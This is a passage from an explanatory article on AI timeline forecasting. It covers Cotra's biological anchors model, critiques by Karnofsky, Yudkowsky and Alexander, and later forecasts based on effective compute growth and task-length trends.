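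She then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years, for two reasons. First, the measured tasks were narrow, with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the computation needed to train one only indirectly, by improving methods for other tasks. Second, a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and controlling a body. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to shorten the times instead.

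Cotra forecasts algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote her explanation that better algorithms should save less compute if an anchor already requires little. In her model, efficiency improves at a fairly constant rate, then levels off as it approaches the cap.

The caps matter as much as the halving times. At Cotra's starting rates, software would reach them after about 20 to 33 years. If efficiency instead rose 3× a year, it would reach the 1,000-fold cap for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years instead of 20, but the total gain would be the same. A forecaster who accepts the faster rate also has to decide whether the cap still makes sense.

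Cotra allowed separately for breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. In her spreadsheet, the probability that none of the anchors provides enough compute falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100. Her separate treatment of breakthroughs resembles Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction between grind and insight, and most of her forecast depends on grind.

In Cotra's model, software improves as time passes, and the halving times would stay the same even if budgets and chips stopped growing. Cotra's forecast therefore assumes, without offering evidence, that software progress doesn't depend on hardware.

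On the hardware side, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030, about 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post sharing the report, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her estimates for 2036 as 2% (conservative), 18% (best guess) and 45% (aggressive).

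Physical compute would eventually reach Cotra's anchors even without software progress. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* estimates that the largest training run would pass the lowest of the six anchors' medians in about August 2030, three of them by 2050 and all six by 2080. That assumes decades of further growth in budgets and chips.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explained Cotra's method to general readers. He focused on AI that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. At the time, training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

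Some critics told Karnofsky that no amount of trial-and-error training would produce human-like reasoning without fundamentally new ideas. He thought they might be right, but that this would make Cotra's forecast too early only if researchers couldn't find those ideas in several decades, with far more money and talent than before. The forecast could also be too late. Researchers might find much more efficient ways to train models, or combine training with ordinary programming. Less capable AI might also earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to speed up progress. Karnofsky found the arguments that the forecast was too late stronger, but he kept his own dates close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side.

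Karnofsky titled a follow-up article *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's estimate can serve as a bound because it is the cost of a brute-force method. If that method works and somebody can afford it by a certain year, better ideas can only make the date earlier. Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound". On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky added that this century would probably take the world from too little compute to run a brain-sized model to plenty, even by conservative estimates. If something else then held AI back, people would have strong incentives and several decades to solve it.

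This use of the method depends much less on software, because underestimating software progress makes a latest date later than necessary but doesn't make it wrong. The bound is soft because the brute-force method might fail, or developers might lack suitable data and training tasks. It also gives no earliest date. A probability such as "more than 10% by 2036" isn't a bound of this kind, and it could be far too low if software improves quickly.

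### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

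Yudkowsky argued that the compute needed for AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. In his view, the brain's computation would be a useful guide only if AI used computation in much the same way. One of his examples was the board game Go. In 2006, a forecaster could have estimated how much compute the Go programs of the time would need to beat a champion, then allowed for gradual improvements. That estimate would have been a poor guide to AlphaGo, which beat a champion in 2016 by combining search with neural networks.

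Open Philanthropy could reply that Cotra's model already includes better algorithms, since it halves the computing requirement every few years. But according to Alexander's review, this accounts for normal progress and not for paradigm shifts, in which researchers replace one approach with another. Yudkowsky also thought AGI would probably arrive before the date Cotra had calculated, because a paradigm shift could make AI much easier to build at any time.

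This objection only slightly weakens Karnofsky's bound, because an unexpected idea that makes AI cheaper brings the date forward. It weakens Cotra's median more, because she treats gradual improvement as the likely path.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander returned to the dispute with four more years of evidence. He found no paradigm shift of the kind he thought Yudkowsky had predicted. Scaling laws had mostly held, and researchers could still express improvements as multiples of compute. The one relevant change, the arrival of reasoning models around 2024, seemed to him too small to explain why the forecast went wrong. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something else. Alexander thinks this was basically right, with deep learning succeeding first.

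His verdict depends partly on what counts as a new paradigm. Early reasoning models gave a gain of about 10× on some tests, so they can look like an ordinary efficiency improvement. But a method that did something entirely new couldn't be expressed as a multiplier in Cotra's model, and several years of smooth progress don't rule out such a method in future.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added, almost as an aside, that her software forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander rejects the main objection, because other assumptions also matter, but thinks the aside identified the most important error.

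### How the forecast changed

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. A commenter on her post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, called the Chinchilla paper evidence against the dates from the neural network anchors, probably because Cotra had assumed that a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 10¹³ training examples. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6 × 10¹⁵, or 600 times as many.

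Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same discovery cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of a notable 2023 model. Both calculations can be right, because they hold different things constant. A developer aiming for a certain loss can save compute by training a smaller model on more text, but if the model must be brain-sized, the extra text requires more compute. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model first, so a software improvement can push its forecast later.

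Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute finished a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected faster software progress than Cotra, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years, but much slower growth in compute. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and the largest training run to cost only $35 million, with that cost doubling every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, a later timeline than Cotra's.

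Epoch AI's estimates showed that the superforecasters' prediction about spending was already too low by 2023, and even the low estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run is $130 million. The superforecasters' result shows that faster software can't make up for very slow growth in compute in this model, partly because the caps stay where Cotra put them.

### Alexander's review of what went wrong

By 2026, most forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander concludes that Cotra's date was about 20 years too late, although many of her other assumptions had held up. AGI hadn't arrived when he wrote, so he compares her forecast with newer ones, and a long delay could still make hers look more accurate.

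He relies on John Crox's 2025 analysis, which used Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose later model built on hers, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but Crox found that it grew 10.7× a year. Physical compute grew 3.6× a year and software efficiency grew 3.0×, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 1.3× for software.

These figures imply that Cotra and Davidson expected physical compute to grow about 2.8× a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the forecast and Epoch AI's figures. The rest is due to compute growing faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, partly because they had left out longer training runs.

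Alexander traces the error in Cotra's estimate of software progress to the use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which was easy to reach. The choice of target can change the measured rate about tenfold, so researchers working on harder tasks may have reduced the compute they needed much faster. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, which is a gain of about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered that to 1.3×, which accounts for roughly 30% of the error. The gap between 1.7× and 3× accounts for the other 70%.

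Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Small errors in yearly growth rates matter more than the choice of anchors, because they compound over decades.

He also argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. But these results don't quite test the anchor, because Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to judge whether a change to a model during training is an improvement, while METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that finished models can do. A model can learn from short examples and still do long tasks. Karnofsky suggested, for instance, that a model trained to write a good next sentence might write an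 entire essay by repeating that step.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is easier to check. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If software had improved 3× a year since 2020, matching such a run with 2020 methods would take about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the anchor's median. No transformative AI followed, which counts against the anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5% weight.

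Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also criticised Cotra for using single values for the rates of software and hardware progress instead of ranges that could change over time. A range for software would have given more weight to early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on that one guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls putting his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. His result supports Alexander's point that the model's structure could produce much earlier dates. It also shows how easily forecasters can choose inputs that lead to a date they already find plausible.

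### A million-fold example

Suppose effective compute has to rise a million-fold before AI reaches some goal. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and software efficiency by a factor of s, the number of years needed is

ln(1,000,000) / (ln g + ln s)

With no software progress at all, physical compute growing 4× a year would take ten years. Software shortens this as follows:

| Software progress | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.4× a year | Compute doesn't grow |
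|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 22.5 years | 50 years |
| 3× a year | 5.6 years | 9.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 10× a year | 3.7 years | 5.2 years | 6 years |

The middle column uses a figure from *Slowdown After 2028*, which projects that compute growth will fall from about 3.55× a year to 1.4× if budgets stop growing and only chips improve.

A forecast can assume that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra typically did, or that it triples every year. Under the slower assumption, a million-fold combined gain from compute and software takes less than three years longer when compute grows quickly, but 37 years longer when compute is flat. Cotra expected compute to grow fairly slowly after 2025, at about 1.9× a year if her trends for prices and spending are combined. At that rate, the million-fold gain takes about 15 years with her software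 assumption and 8 years with the faster one.

The table assumes that neither discovering software gains nor benefiting from them depends on compute. This assumption matters most in the last column. If software progress ran at half speed after a halt, as Forethought's comparison suggests, the 12.6 years at 3× a year would become 25.

Slower growth in research effort would be an even bigger problem. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year because research effort also tripled every year, with a returns parameter of 1. If total effort then stopped growing, software would be only about 15 times more efficient after 12.6 years, rather than the million times that continued tripling would give.

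Some estimates of software progress are higher than 10× a year. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would reduce the time with flat compute to 3.4 years. But that estimate is for catch-up progress, and the table is about a goal that no model has reached, so the estimate shouldn't be included unless there is evidence that frontier progress is as fast.

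### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's idea of an effective compute requirement but no longer treated software progress as a fixed trend. In his model, AI gradually automates more tasks, including the research that improves algorithms and chips, so better AI speeds up further AI progress. He focused mainly on "takeoff", the period between AI that could automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

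According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the same model, the date moved to 2030, so the corrected rates made a slightly larger difference than the feedback did. This gives some support to Alexander's emphasis on measuring software progress. Other recent forecasts agree with the 2030 date, but this isn't independent confirmation because many of them draw on the same few years of rapid progress.

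The corrected figure of 3× a year also comes from a period when compute was growing, so it may be a bad input for a forecast in which that growth slows.

Other forecasts kept the same general structure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has separate parts for the compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost and availability of compute. Its default values give a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo use models of this type and treat better algorithms as reducing the compute needed. Ege Erdil agrees that such models deserve a lot of weight but thinks they probably miss important considerations.

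### Forecasts based on task length and research speed

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 start from what AI systems can do instead of how much compute they need. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it has doubled every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months in the longer trend since 2019. If the faster trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI systems could do month-long programming tasks that need little background knowledge.

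The choice of trend matters a great deal, because over four years a seven-month doubling time gives a 116-fold increase and a four-month one gives more than 4,000-fold. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt used a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that reaching month-long tasks at an 80% success rate would take four years. He had little confidence in extrapolating that far, because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of the period, but progress might also become much faster than a steady exponential.

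This approach has three advantages over Cotra's. Forecasters don't have to estimate the brain's computation or how much compute a better algorithm saves. The measure includes post-training, tools and longer reasoning, which studies of pre-training efficiency leave out. Forecasters can also find out quickly when they are wrong. Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Less than two months later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. In January she had also given near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 a 10% chance, according to a summary on the Planned Obsolescence forum page.

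But a trend in task length doesn't show how much progress came from compute and how much from software. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and growth in training compute directly accounts for half of this rate. That trend is consistent with two different outcomes if compute stops growing. If software progress continued unchanged, the doubling time would rise to eight months. If software progress depended entirely on experiments continuing to grow, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their slowdown model, growth in the time horizon would eventually fade.

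Greenblatt deals with this partly by adding his own judgement about compute. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he expected growth in compute to slow perhaps around 2029. He also thought reinforcement learning would soon use up its available compute, but that much better algorithms for it were still possible. Extrapolating task length alone would not account for either point.

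The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, combines the two approaches. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of the project's model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. The model therefore uses task length instead of the brain as its anchor, but still relies on effective compute to forecast a date. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

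The later update adds evidence from AI companies' revenue and from "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to the input required for a model of automated research. But revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI, so it is even weaker evidence than task length of where an improvement came from.

Evidence about research speed can also change a forecast in two ways. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reasons that if AI is more useful for research than he had thought, it is closer to various milestones and should also progress towards them faster. He had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 and now expects it to be faster. Expecting faster progress is reasonable only if a shortage of experiments doesn't hold up the extra research.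 Recent measurements of uplift can't show whether it would, because they come from companies whose computing power was still growing rapidly.
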